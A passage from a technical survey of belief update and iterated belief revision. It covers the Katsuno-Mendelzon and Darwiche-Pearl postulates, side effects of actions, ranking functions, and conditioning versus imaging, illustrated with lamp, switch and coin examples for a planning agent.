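Herzig and Rifi compare ten update operations and find that most of them violate most of the postulates. They mainly blame the postulates, and defend only one of those violated. They argue that an update by "p or q" should allow both to be true, which they give as a reason to reject two of the postulates. According to Lang, they regard U1, U3 and U8 as uncontroversial, and U4 to a lesser extent. They also compare how the operations handle disjunctions and general laws, and judge only two of the ten satisfactory.

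Some alternatives replace minimal change with a rule about which atomic sentences an update may affect. The update can change those sentences in any way that makes the new sentence true, but must leave the rest unchanged. The helper can then switch on A, B or both. In *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*, Doherty modifies Winslett's approach to allow such disjunctive updates.

These rules also have problems. If an update can affect every atomic sentence that appears in the new sentence, then updating by "heads or not heads" correctly leaves open whether the coin shows heads. But updating by the logically equivalent "it is raining or it is not raining" leaves open whether it is raining instead, which violates U4. If an update can affect only the atomic sentences that make a difference to whether the new sentence is true, U4 holds, but updating by a logical truth changes nothing,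 so the agent still believes that the coin shows heads. The agent can also forget too much. If A is already on and the helper makes sure that A or B is on, the agent stops believing that A is on. Herzig, Lang and Marquis, in *Propositional update operators based on formula/literal dependence*, address this by treating an atomic sentence and its negation separately.

### Side effects

In an example that Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1990, a light is on exactly when two switches are both up or both down. The left switch is up and the right one is down, so the light is off. Someone then puts the left switch down. The light should come on, but the possible models approach allows two outcomes:

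| Right switch | Light | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Down | On | Left switch, light |
| Up | Off | Left switch, right switch |

When the agent moves one switch, the update allows two outcomes: the light comes on, or the other switch also moves and the light stays off. Both are minimal because neither set of changes contains the other. If the agent scores 10 for having the light on and loses 1 for moving the switch, the correct score is 9, but the update also allows −1.

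Winslett's own example has the same problem. Aunt Agatha's living room has two ventilation ducts in the floor, one blocked by a television and the other by a bird cage, so the room is stuffy. A newspaper and a magazine are lying on the floor. When her robot moves the television off its duct and onto the floor, the air should clear. The possible models approach allows six outcomes, and in one of them the newspaper flies onto the free duct. This counts as a minimal change because, although the newspaper moves, the duct stays blocked and the room stays stuffy.

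Winslett's remedy is to give avoiding changes of location priority over avoiding changes in stuffiness or in which ducts are blocked, which leaves only the expected outcome. But Winslett points out that the newspaper might fly onto a duct if the ducts sucked in air strongly enough. The agent therefore needs to know something about the ducts before it can set the priorities.

But ranking kinds of facts doesn't always work. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher 1997) describes a circuit in which a two-way switch sends current either to a bulb or to a relay, which can pull the bulb's switch open. At first the two-way switch is set to the relay, but no current flows because the relay's switch is open. When someone closes the relay's switch, the relay should pull the bulb's switch open.

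The simple light only required assuming that a bulb changes more readily than a switch. Here the same assumption also allows the two-way switch to move over to the bulb, leaving the relay without current. Each outcome moves one extra switch, so the assumption ranks them equally. One could rank the bulb's switch as easier to move than the two-way switch, but only after working out what the relay does.

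In another of Thielscher's circuits, minimal change rules out an outcome that can occur. Closing a switch sends current to a bulb and a relay at once, and the relay then cuts off the bulb. The bulb may flash first, and a detector that stays on after any flash may register it. The outcome in which the detector comes on has all the changes of the other outcome plus one more, so it isn't minimal. An agent that relied on minimal change and wanted to keep the detector off would wrongly conclude that closing the switch was safe.

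Thielscher concludes that the aim is "not to minimize change but to avoid changes that are not caused". His method applies the action's direct effect, then adds indirect effects one at a time until the result obeys all the constraints of the circuit. It adds them using causal laws such as "closing the first switch causes the light to come on, if the second is closed". Unlike the constraints, these laws distinguish cause from effect. The constraint for the simple light treats the light and the right switch alike, even though a switch can affect the light and not the other way round. A program can derive the causal laws from the constraints, but only after someone has specified which things can influence which.

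### Facts that have lost their reasons

Minimal change can also keep a fact after the reason for it has gone. In an example from Pavel Tichý (1976), Jones always wears his hat in bad weather. In fine weather he wears it or leaves it on the peg at random. Today the weather is bad, so he is wearing it. Veltman (2005), in *Making Counterfactual Assumptions*, expects people to reject the claim that Jones would be wearing his hat if the weather were fine, since he might have left it on the peg. But changing only the weather is a smaller change than changing both the weather and the hat, so in the possible models approach he would still be wearing it.

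One response, suggested by David Lewis, is to give little or no weight to particular facts, such as Jones wearing his hat. Veltman replies with a variant of the story. Before Jones opens the curtains, he tosses a coin to decide whether to wear his hat if the weather is fine. Today it landed heads, meaning that he would wear it. The weather is bad, and he is wearing his hat. Now it seems right that he would be wearing it if the weather were fine, and this depends on a particular fact, the result of the toss.

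Veltman's solution is to keep only facts that don't depend on others. A *basis* for a world is a smallest set of its facts that, together with the general laws, implies all its other facts. To suppose p, the agent removes just enough from the basis that not-p no longer follows, and then adds p.

In Tichý's case, the basis contains the fact that the weather is bad, but not the fact that Jones is wearing his hat, which follows from the weather by law. Once the bad weather is removed, nothing left in the basis implies that he is wearing the hat, so the agent has no opinion about it. In the variant, Jones wears his hat exactly when the weather is bad or the coin lands heads, and the basis contains both the bad weather and the coin's landing heads. The coin result remains after the weather is removed, and it implies that he would be wearing the hat.

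The update postulates allow Veltman's answer to Tichý's case, because an ordering can put the two fine-weather worlds equally close to the actual one. The mistake comes from giving every changed fact equal weight when measuring closeness. In the coin toss, however, U2 itself rules out the right answer.

Veltman's method still doesn't solve the problem of the two switches, because the rule that the light is on exactly when the switches agree doesn't specify which facts depend on which. Any two of the three facts (the left switch's position, the right switch's position and the state of the light) determine the third, so each pair is a basis. When the agent supposes that the left switch is down, it may keep the right switch's position and conclude that the light comes on, or keep the light off and conclude that the right switch moves.

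Veltman discusses a pair of examples that show the same difficulty. In one, King Ludwig is in his castle whenever the flag is up and the lights are on. The lights are on now, but the flag is down and the king is away. The philosopher Angelika Kratzer judged that if the flag were up, the king would be in the castle. Veltman's theory doesn't give this result, because it also allows the lights to be off in that case.

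Veltman compares this with three sisters whose bed has room for only two. Whenever Ann and Billie are in it, Carol sleeps on the floor. Tonight Billie and Carol are in the bed and Ann is on the floor. If Ann were in the bed, Carol might be on the floor, but so might Billie. The two stories have the same logical form, so a rule that uses only the form of the laws and the facts can't give different answers for them. Veltman leaves open what explains the difference.

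### Adding time

Another response is to keep revision and describe time explicitly. Friedman and Halpern rank histories by plausibility, where a history specifies the state of the world at each moment. When the agent observes something, it discards the histories that conflict with the observation and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible histories that remain. Revision and update both work this way but start from different rankings.

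Friedman and Halpern's analysis shows that update rests on some strong assumptions. The ranking must favour histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible, so the agent always explains an observation by a recent change. The agent must also learn nothing from observing p except that p is true. In their counterexample, a trekker in Nepal sees that it is raining in Boston and might infer that cable television has reached Nepal. Irreversible changes cause a further problem. No ordinary event makes a broken vase whole again, but U3 requires every consistent update to have a consistent result, so the agent can't conclude that the change is impossible.

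Friedman and Halpern then replace each sentence p with dated sentences ("p is true at time 0", "p is true at time 1" and so on). This makes update very nearly the same as AGM revision. The only difference is that update's ranking of histories may leave some pairs uncompared, which AGM does not allow.

Suppose the agent believes that lamps A and B are either both on or both off at time 0, and expects neither to change by time 1. It then revises by "B is on at time 1". If it compares every pair of histories, it ranks "both on throughout" above the history in which both are off at first and then B comes on, so it concludes that A is on. To get the same result as update, it must compare only histories that start the same way. Both histories then survive, and the agent has no opinion about whether A is on.

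Ordinary AGM revision also works, as noted earlier, if the agent has a separate sentence for its own action. Suppose it believes the following:

- The lamps match at time 0.
- A is on at time 1 exactly when it is on at time 0.
- B is on at time 1 exactly when it is on at time 0 or the agent presses B's switch in between.

If the agent hasn't decided whether to press, "I press B's switch" is consistent with its other beliefs, so revision adds it without giving any of them up. The agent then believes that either both lamps stay on, or both start off and only B comes on. Update gave the same outcomes. If the agent instead believes that it won't press and learns "B is on at time 1", it correctly concludes that B was on all along and that A is on too. The same operation works in both cases because the agent revises by a different sentence in each.

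Dated revision can also draw conclusions that update can't. In an example from Lang, either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then someone sees Bob leave. One should conclude that Alice isn't there. But U8 requires updating each world separately, so the world in which only Alice was in the office remains possible. Dated revision rules that world out, because Bob must have been in the office to leave it.

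These results suggest that an agent doesn't need update to *learn* about a changing world, as long as its language has dates and it knows how one state leads to the next. But adding dates doesn't remove the difference between learning and supposing, which also appeared in the Oswald and Kennedy example. In Veltman's example, a detective is convinced that the butler killed a duchess. If the detective *supposes* that the butler didn't kill her, she might still be alive, but if the detective *discovers* that he didn't, she is still dead and the case is open again.

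Dating the propositions also doesn't help if pressing B's switch is evidence about lamp A, as cooperating is evidence about the other player in a prisoner's dilemma between similar agents. If the agent believes it will press the switch only if A is already on, revising by "I press B's switch" makes it conclude that A was on at time 0, although pressing can't change the past. Update leaves A as it was in each world the agent considers possible.

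### Events and effect laws

If the agent has to know how states follow one another anyway, it can derive the closeness orderings from that knowledge. Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* starts with a list of possible events and specifies which worlds each event could lead to from any given world. The agent also ranks the events by plausibility in each world. To update by p, it finds the most plausible events that could have made p true and then predicts their other effects.

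In Boutilier's example, Fred earns $40,000 and works in either Purchasing or Finance. A database then records his salary as $50,000. If he works in Purchasing, he has probably kept his rank, because a $10,000 raise is more plausible there than a promotion. If he works in Finance, he has probably been promoted, because raises that large usually come with a promotion there. The agent draws both conclusions from facts about the two departments, without judging which worlds are most alike.

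Boutilier proves that this method satisfies all eight postulates under two assumptions. The first, which guarantees U2, is that the most plausible event in every world is that nothing happens. The second is that, for any world and any consistent sentence, some event could make that sentence true. Adding a "miracle", an event that could lead to any world but is less plausible than every other event, always satisfies the second assumption. But Boutilier thinks an agent often does better to admit it has no explanation. For example, if someone dips litmus paper into what they believe is an acid and the paper turns blue, they should conclude that the liquid was a base all along.

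del Val and Shoham (1993), in *Deriving Properties of Belief Update from Theories of Action (II)*, also derive update from a theory of action, and find reasonable operations that violate the postulates. Boutilier objects that their approach invents an action to bring about each new sentence, instead of looking for its cause among known events.

However, looking for a cause can mislead an agent that is choosing an action. Suppose both lamps are off at dusk, and a caretaker usually switches both on then. If the agent updates by "B is on", the most plausible cause is the caretaker, so it concludes that A is on too. It then scores pressing B's switch at 9 instead of −1. The agent should instead work out the effects of pressing the switch, since that is the event it is considering.

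The *situation calculus*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced in 1969, works directly with actions. It writes do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing a in situation s. In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed giving one law for each changeable fact, stating exactly when it will be true after any action. If the only actions are pressing the two switches, which turn the lamps on but not off, the laws are:

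On_A(do(a, s)) ↔ a = press_A ∨ On_A(s)

On_B(do(a, s)) ↔ a = press_B ∨ On_B(s)

To find out what pressing B's switch does to lamp A, the agent puts press_B for a in the first law. Since press_B isn't press_A, what remains is

On_A(do(press_B, s)) ↔ On_A(s)

So A would be on after the agent pressed B's switch if and only if A is on now. This turns a question about an action into a question about the present, which the agent may be able to answer from what it already believes. The laws cover every action, including those the agent is certain it won't take.

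The other examples work similarly. In the two-switch example, laws determine the positions of the switches, and those positions determine whether the light is on. The law for the right switch doesn't involve moving the left one, so the right switch stays put and the light comes on. For the coin, languages that build on this approach have rules such as "tossing causes heads or causes tails", which don't depend on what the coin showed before.

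### What is left for minimal change

Researchers in artificial intelligence had tried minimal change first. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the example that did most to discourage them, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. The victim should die, but in another history the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each history contains one abnormal change, so minimizing such changes doesn't favour either. Preferring histories in which changes happen as late as possible gives the right answer here but fails in other examples.

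Reiter's laws still include a kind of minimal change. Each law lists everything that can alter a fact, so the fact stays the same unless something on its list happens. The laws therefore solve the frame problem without a separate statement for every fact that each action doesn't change. But assuming that nothing changes without a listed cause is useful only if the lists are right. If the law for lamp A also mentioned press_B, the agent would expect B's switch to light both lamps, and the assumption would give it no reason to doubt this.

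Minimal change has a larger role when the agent learns something. *Belief revision and projection in the epistemic situation calculus* (Schwering, Lakemeyer and Pagnucco, 2017) combines effect laws with belief revision. In its example, an agent drops a gift box that it believes is empty. The effect laws cover the physical change by specifying that dropping the box breaks anything fragile inside. When the agent then hears a clink, it revises its mistaken belief that the box was empty and concludes that something in it has broken.

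This combination requires the agent to change its beliefs more than once, since it may act and observe several times. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* that both the AGM postulates and Katsuno and Mendelzon's allow unreasonable results when an agent makes one change after another.

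## Darwiche–Pearl revision and ranking functions

To score a multi-step plan, such as "switch on B, then look into the other room, then decide about A", the agent has to suppose that it switches on B and then, within that supposition, suppose that it finds A off.

The AGM postulates give little guidance on a second revision. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, point out that when an AGM postulate mentions two revisions, both start from the same belief set. If an agent with belief set K revises by p and then by q, the postulates settle the result only when q is consistent with K ∗ p, in which case the result is K ∗ (p ∧ q). If q contradicts K ∗ p, the agent needs an ordering to determine its new beliefs, but the first revision gave it only a new belief set.

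For example, suppose the agent believes that lamps A and B are both off. It considers "only B is on" the most plausible alternative, followed by "only A is on" and "both are on", which it finds equally plausible. It then learns that at least one lamp is on, and concludes that only B is. Next, it learns that A is on. If it had learned this without the first report, it would have no opinion about B. After the first report, AGM also allows it to conclude that B is on, or that B is off. Yet the first report adds no information to the second, because "A is on" entails "at least one lamp is on".

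### Four postulates for the next step

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve an agent's conditional beliefs as evidence arrives, and they added four more postulates. The new postulates apply to an *epistemic state*, which is a belief set together with the ordering that determines how it will be revised. Let S be an epistemic state, Bel(S) its belief set, and S ∗ p the state that results from revising S by p.

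| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Condition on the ordering after revising by p |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q entails p, then Bel((S ∗ p) ∗ q) = Bel(S ∗ q) | Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves |
| DP2 | If q entails ¬p, then Bel((S ∗ p) ∗ q) = Bel(S ∗ q) | Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves |
| DP3 | If p ∈ Bel(S ∗ q), then p ∈ Bel((S ∗ p) ∗ q) | A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world stays more plausible |
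| DP4 | If ¬p ∉ Bel(S ∗ q), then ¬p ∉ Bel((S ∗ p) ∗ q) | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world stays so |

Darwiche and Pearl proved that an AGM operator satisfies each postulate exactly when its orderings meet the condition beside it.

In the example, the second report entails the first, so DP1 requires the agent to end up as if it had heard only the second, with no opinion about B. DP2 requires the same when the second report contradicts the first. DP3 and DP4 prevent an earlier report from counting against itself. Under DP3, if learning q would lead the agent to believe p, then it must also believe p after learning p and then q. Under DP4, if learning q would not lead the agent to disbelieve p, then learning p and then q must not lead it to disbelieve p either.

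### Why a belief set is not enough

Darwiche and Pearl first published the postulates in 1994, as conditions on belief sets. Freund and Lehmann showed that in this form DP2 contradicts AGM. Revising any belief set K by a contradiction produces the inconsistent belief set. If this set is then revised by a logical truth T, DP2 requires the result to be K ∗ T, because T entails the negation of the contradiction. For a consistent K, K ∗ T is K itself. But the second revision always starts from the same inconsistent set, so it can have only one result, and all consistent belief sets would have to be the same.

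The lamp example shows that the conflict doesn't depend on contradictory reports. One agent believes that both lamps are off, and another believes that only A is on. Both learn that both lamps are on, so they now have the same belief set. Then both learn that B is off. By DP2, each should now believe what it would have believed if it had heard only this last report. Both agents initially believed that B was off, so the first should again believe that both lamps are off, and the second that only A is on. No function of their shared belief set can give both results.

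An epistemic state solves this by keeping information that is missing from the belief set. After the first report, the two agents have the same beliefs but different orderings, so they can respond differently to the second. According to *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), Freund and Lehmann's criticism prompted Darwiche and Pearl to weaken the AGM postulate of Extensionality. The weaker version requires equivalent sentences to produce the same beliefs only when the agent starts from the same epistemic state. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern confirm that the revised postulates are consistent with AGM if agents never revise by a contradiction.

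Freund and Lehmann preferred to keep belief sets and add a different postulate: if two belief sets both contain ¬q, revising either one by q must give the same result. In effect, an agent that believes ¬q and then learns q forgets its old beliefs and adopts q, along with whatever it takes to be normal when q is true. In their example, someone expects rain in both Paris and Orléans, then learns that the sky over Paris is cloudless. If a cloudless sky in Paris normally means no rain in Orléans, this person should stop expecting rain in either city. The postulate implies DP1, DP3, DP4 and part of DP2.

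The postulate would be a poor rule for an agent choosing whether to press B's switch. Two agents may both believe that B is off, while one believes that A is on and the other believes that A is off. When they suppose that B is on, the postulate requires them to reach the same belief set, so at least one must change its belief about A.

### Three ways to reorder the worlds

The DP postulates still leave a choice of operators. Chandler and Booth (2020), in *Revision by Conditionals*, define the three best known.

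- *Natural revision* moves the most plausible p-worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the ordering alone.
- *Restrained revision* does the same, and also breaks ties between the remaining worlds in favour of those where p is true.
- *Lexicographic revision* moves all the p-worlds ahead of all the others, and keeps the old order within each group.

Suppose the agent with the ordering above learns that B is on:

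| | Most plausible | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Neither | Only B | Only A, both | |
| Natural | Only B | Neither | Only A, both | |
| Restrained | Only B | Neither | Both | Only A |
| Lexicographic | Only B | Both | Neither | Only A |

All three operators give the same belief set, but their results differ after the next report. If the agent then learns that A is on, natural revision leaves it with no opinion about B, even though it had just learned that B is on. Under the other two, it concludes that both lamps are on. If it learns instead that the lamps match, it concludes that both are off under natural and restrained revision, but that both are on under lexicographic revision.

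In 2007 Jin and Thielscher proposed a further postulate, Independence, that rules out the first of these results. It requires the agent to believe p after learning p and then q, unless learning q alone would have made it disbelieve p. Here learning alone that A is on would not have made the agent disbelieve that B is on, so it must still believe that B is on.

The second disagreement is harder to settle because it depends on what kind of information the agent received. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) gives the example of a hunter who believes that a bird is red because a postman saw a red bird in a thicket. After finding no bird there, the hunter has no reason left to expect red birds. A zoologist who reads that red birds have begun to settle in the area should expect them in other thickets too. The hunter's information applies only to the most plausible situation, as in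 natural revision, while the zoologist's applies to all situations, as in lexicographic revision.

Chandler and Booth report that researchers broadly agree that the DP postulates need strengthening but disagree on how. Chandler and Booth also doubt the assumption, behind all three operators, that an epistemic state contains only an ordering of worlds.

### Ranking functions

An ordering leaves out how far apart the worlds are. A *ranking function*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988, assigns each world a whole number as its degree of disbelief, with at least one world at 0. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. The agent believes a sentence when its negation has a rank above 0.

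Spohn also gave a rule for conditioning a ranking function on evidence, which Hunter (2016) states as addition in *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision*. If the evidence for p has strength d, the agent adds d to the rank of every world where p is false, then lowers all the ranks equally so that the lowest is 0.

Suppose the agent gives the four lamp worlds the ranks in the second column below, which fit the ordering used so far. It then receives evidence that B is on, with strength 2 or strength 4:

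| World | Before | After evidence of strength 2 | After evidence of strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A | 3 | 4 | 6 |

With strength 2, for example, "neither" rises to 2 and "only A" to 5. "Only B" now has the lowest rank, 1, so the agent subtracts 1 from every rank. Evidence of strength 1 would have left "neither" and "only B" tied, so the agent would have had no opinion about B.

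The weaker evidence produces the same order as restrained revision, and the stronger evidence produces the same order as lexicographic revision. So if the agent now learns that the lamps match, it decides that B was off all along if its evidence about B was weak, and that A must be on too if that evidence was strong. This seems a better answer than either operator gives by itself.

Conditioning satisfies the DP postulates. It moves all the p-worlds by the same amount, so their order doesn't change, and the same is true of the ¬p-worlds. This gives DP1 and DP2. The p-worlds gain on the ¬p-worlds by d, so no p-world can fall behind a ¬p-world, which gives DP3 and DP4. Success also requires the agent to end up believing p, which happens whenever d is greater than p's initial rank. Darwiche and Pearl used a rule of this kind, with d always one more than that rank, to show that their postulates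 are consistent.

Hunter extends ranks to infinite numbers, which are relevant to options that an agent is sure it won't take. In his example, a dog owner assigns a rank of 10 to the worlds where the dog is overweight and an infinite rank to the worlds where it can fly. Five reports of strength 2 bring "overweight" level with "not overweight", but no finite number of such reports can do the same for flying. The owner can still learn that if the dog can fly, it has hollow bones, because this reorders only the worlds with infinite ranks.

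An agent could treat an action it has ruled out in the same way. Conditional probability gives 0/0 for such an action, while a ranking function still orders the worlds where the agent takes it, so it can say what the agent should expect there. That passes the first of the six tests, but the agent still has to get the ranks right. (One approach combines ranking functions with causal graphs.)

### Reports and actions

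Darwiche and Pearl designed their postulates for evidence about a world that stays the same. A planner needs to suppose one action after another, each of which may change the world, and the postulates that preserve its conditional beliefs when evidence arrives can give wrong answers when applied to these actions.

Suppose both lamps are off, a helper switches on at least one, and the agent believes that the helper chose B. If the agent then switches on A, B should still be on, but DP1 leaves the agent with no opinion about B, as in the case of the two reports. Guan and colleagues give a similar counterexample. A robot places some glasses on an empty table, they all turn out to be dirty, and the robot then adds some clean ones. The table now has both kinds, but DP1 may require the agent to have no opinion about whether any are dirty, as if the robot had only been asked for clean glasses.

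DP2 has the same problem. Both lamps are off, and the agent supposes that it turns both on and then turns B off. "B is off" contradicts "both are on", so DP2 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed on supposing only that B is off. The agent already believed at the start that B was off, so it returns to its initial belief that both lamps are off, although nothing has turned A off. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a robot moves a book and a novel to the left side of a table and then moves the novel to the right. If the agent didn't know at first where either was, DP2 makes it forget that the book is on the left.

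Even reversing a single action can cause the problem if the action leaves a trace. Suppose an agent has a fresh match, and values a moment's light at 3 and having a fresh match afterwards at 10. It considers lighting the match and then blowing it out. The match is already unlit, so supposing only "the match is unlit" changes nothing. By DP2, supposing "the match is lit" and then "the match is unlit" must therefore also leave the agent believing that it has a fresh match. So it scores the plan at 13 and prefers it to leaving the match alone, which scores 10. The plan's correct score is 3, because the match would be burnt.

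DP2 gives the right result for the match if the two sentences are *reports*. Someone who hears that the match is lit, and then hears from a better source that it is not, should go back to thinking that it is fresh. The lamp example is less clear, even with reports. If one person said that both lamps were on, their mistake about B is a reason to distrust what they said about A, but it gives little reason to doubt A if a different person reported on each lamp. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* connects the controversial DP2 with Recovery, the contraction postulate that caused the trouble in Levi's coin example. Under both postulates, the agent gets back beliefs that it held before an intermediate step.

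Adding times to the sentences removes the conflict. "The match is lit at noon" and "the match is unlit at one" are consistent, so DP2 doesn't apply to them. An agent that knows that burning uses up a match will conclude that the match is burnt, but the postulates don't supply that law.

DP2 also excludes some bad operators, so simply dropping it is not a solution. One such operator is *full-meet* revision, which keeps only the consequences of p when p contradicts the agent's beliefs. If an agent using it believes that lamps A and B are both off, then supposes that B is on and then that B is off, it ends up with no opinion about A. Under DP2, it would again believe that A is off, which is the right answer whether the agent heard two reports or pressed a switch twice.

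The failure is worse with several agents. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) extends the AGM and DP postulates to models that represent what each agent believes about the world and about the other agents' beliefs. Their version of full-meet revision satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4 but not DP2. If one agent accepts a sentence and then its negation, all the other agents lose their beliefs about the world as well. They also define a less drastic operator that preserves the other agents' beliefs about the world, but it satisfies DP1 and DP2 only under further restrictions.

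Parikh's relevance condition is another way to protect the belief about A, but it can conflict with the DP postulates. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki discovered this in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, and Aravanis, Peppas and Williams strengthened the result in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (2019). The plan of turning both lamps on and then B off shows the conflict with DP2. After the first step, the agent's beliefs divide into "A is on" and "B is on", and "B is off" concerns only the second. The relevance condition therefore requires the agent to keep believing that A is on, while DP2 requires it to believe that A is off. The relevance condition gives the right answer here if the atomic sentences are about the individual lamps.

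Guan and colleagues found that DP3 and DP4 can be added to Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update, but that DP1 and DP2 each conflict with them. The update postulates alone allow strange results, so Guan and colleagues don't conclude that update can do without such rules. In one of their examples, a robot moves either a book or a novel to the left side of a table, and then makes sure that the novel is there. The postulates allow the agent to lose its belief that a toy is still on the right.

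However, that example depends on a bad closeness ordering for one of the worlds. If the orderings correctly represent what each action does, an agent can handle a sequence of actions by updating repeatedly with the same orderings. Turning both lamps on takes "neither" to "both", and then turning B off takes "both" to "only A". The orderings don't have to change between the two steps, because the effect of a switch depends on the wiring and the lamps' current state, not on what the agent used to believe. In the match example, the worlds have to distinguish a fresh match from a burnt one.

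### Acting and then looking

A plan that includes observations needs revision as well as update. In *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2011) show why the obvious method of updating for each action and revising for each observation, in sequence, can go wrong.

In their example, an agent believes it is holding litmus paper, which turns red in an acid and blue in a base. It dips the paper into a beaker of unknown liquid, so it now believes that the paper is red or blue. It then sees that the paper is still white. This contradicts its beliefs, and AGM allows it to conclude that it is holding white litmus paper. But litmus paper can't be white after being dipped, so the agent should conclude that the paper was never litmus paper, and it should still have no opinion about the liquid.

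Hunter and Delgrande's solution is to revise the agent's beliefs about the *initial* state. It has three steps:

1. Find all the initial states from which the actions would have led to what the agent observed.
2. Revise the agent's initial beliefs by the claim that one of these was the actual initial state.
3. Work out what the actions would do from there.

The paper can be white after a dip only if it wasn't litmus, so the agent first revises its belief about the paper and then predicts the result of dipping it.

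The same method explains the difference between finding lamp B on and switching it on. Suppose the agent believes that the lamps match, and then sees that B is on:

| What the agent did first | Initial worlds that fit the observation | Revised initial beliefs | Present beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both, only B | Both | Both |
| Pressed B's switch | All four | Both, neither | Both, only B |

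If the agent did nothing, B must have been on already, so A is on too. If it pressed the switch, B would be on whatever the initial state, so the agent learns nothing from seeing it on. The agent's initial beliefs and observation are the same in both rows, so only its action explains why its conclusions about A should differ.

This also lets the agent score the plan it started with. Suppose it receives 10 if A is on at the end and loses 1 for each switch it presses. It presses B's switch and looks into the other room. If A is on, both lamps must have been on at the start, and the agent can stop with a payoff of 9. If A is off, both must have been off at the start. The agent then presses A's switch and ends with 8.

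When there are several observations, the agent turns each into a condition on the initial state and revises once by all of them together. The DP postulates govern successive revisions, so they don't apply here. If the observations can't all be correct, Hunter and Delgrande have the agent rank them by reliability and discard the less reliable ones as needed.

The method assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions took place, that they never fail, and that nothing else changes the world. It also needs a complete description of what each action does in each state, and all its answers about the effects of actions come from this description. Revision only narrows down which state the agent started in. The agent never revises its beliefs by the fact that it acted, so it never treats its choice as evidence about anything earlier. This suits a causal decision theorist but not an evidential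 one.

### Whether experience can correct an ordering

An agent that starts with a bad ordering might be able to improve it through experience. Postulates constrain individual revisions, so they don't show whether a long series of revisions could do this. Liberatore therefore classifies operators by their *abilities*, meaning which orderings they can reach from which others through some sequence of revisions.

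Lexicographic revision can produce any ordering from a *flat* one, in which all worlds are equally plausible. It can also reverse the order of any two worlds, but once it has ranked one above the other, it can't make them equally plausible again. Full-meet revision can make worlds equally plausible, but it can't reverse a whole ordering. Some less familiar operators, such as severe revision, can turn any ordering into any other except the flat one. No revision can produce the flat ordering, because each revision adds a belief.

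So with lexicographic revision, an agent that wrongly ranks "both" above "only B" could in principle correct this. Its evidence may not lead it to do so, but the research on learning that Aravanis (2025) summarises in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* is partly encouraging. Under suitable assumptions, conditioning and lexicographic revision can find the truth in every problem where some method can, whereas natural revision sometimes fails.

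But these methods find the truth only about which world is actual. An agent that knows for certain that both lamps are off ranks the right world first, but it may still rank "both" ahead of "only B". Further reports that both lamps are off will not correct this. The agent would have to press B's switch and look, or learn about the wiring in some other way.

Making two worlds equally plausible matters for actions that involve chance. An agent that believed a coin would land heads and then learns that the coin is fair should stop ranking heads above tails, but lexicographic revision can't make this change. Even with an operator that can make it, the new ranking doesn't determine whether the agent should pay 1 for a toss that pays 10 on tails. The toss is worth paying for if the probability of tails is 0.5 but not if it is 0.05, and an agent could rank heads and tails equally in either case.

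## Probabilities: conditioning and imaging

To decide whether the toss is worth 1, the agent needs the probability of tails on the supposition that it tosses the coin. There are two standard ways to get such a probability from the ones it already has. *Conditioning* on p discards the worlds where p is false and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

P(w | p) = P(w) / P(p) if p is true at w, and 0 otherwise

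*Imaging* on p, which Lewis introduced in the 1976 paper that contains his triviality result, moves the probability of each world where p is false to the closest world where p is true. Let f(w, p) be the closest p-world to w, which is w itself if p is already true there. The image of P on p is then

P^p(v) = Σ P(w), summing over every world w with f(w, p) = v

Lewis's example has three worlds with probability 1/3 each. The sentence p is true at the first two, and the second is the closest p-world to the third. Conditioning on p gives the first two worlds 1/2 each. Imaging leaves the first at 1/3 and raises the second to 2/3.

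Lewis considered both changes minimal, in different senses. Imaging involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds", whereas conditioning in effect gives half of the third world's probability to the first, which is less like the third than the second is. But conditioning keeps the ratios between the probabilities of p-worlds, so the first two worlds remain equally likely, while imaging makes the second twice as likely as the first. These two senses are the earlier local and global readings of "minimal", applied to probabilities.

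Suppose each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the lamps match. If closeness depends on how many lamps differ, supposing "B is on" has these results:

| World | Before | Conditioning | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the switch alone scores 5. Conditioning gives switching a score of 9, and imaging gives it the correct score of 4.

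Probabilities also determine whether an agent should buy the ticket that costs 4 and pays 10 if lamp A is on. An agent that images values the ticket at 5 whether or not it switches on B, so it buys. An agent that conditions on "B is on" values the ticket at 10 as part of a plan to switch on B, and would pay as much as 9 for it.

In the lamp example, imaging is the wrong rule for someone who merely sees a light in B's window. That person should conclude that A is on, but imaging would discard this evidence about A and leave the probability at one half. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Imaging Uncertainty*, stay neutral on whether imaging can also be a rule for learning, and cite experiments suggesting that a version of it best describes how people change their probabilities.

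### When pressing the switch is news

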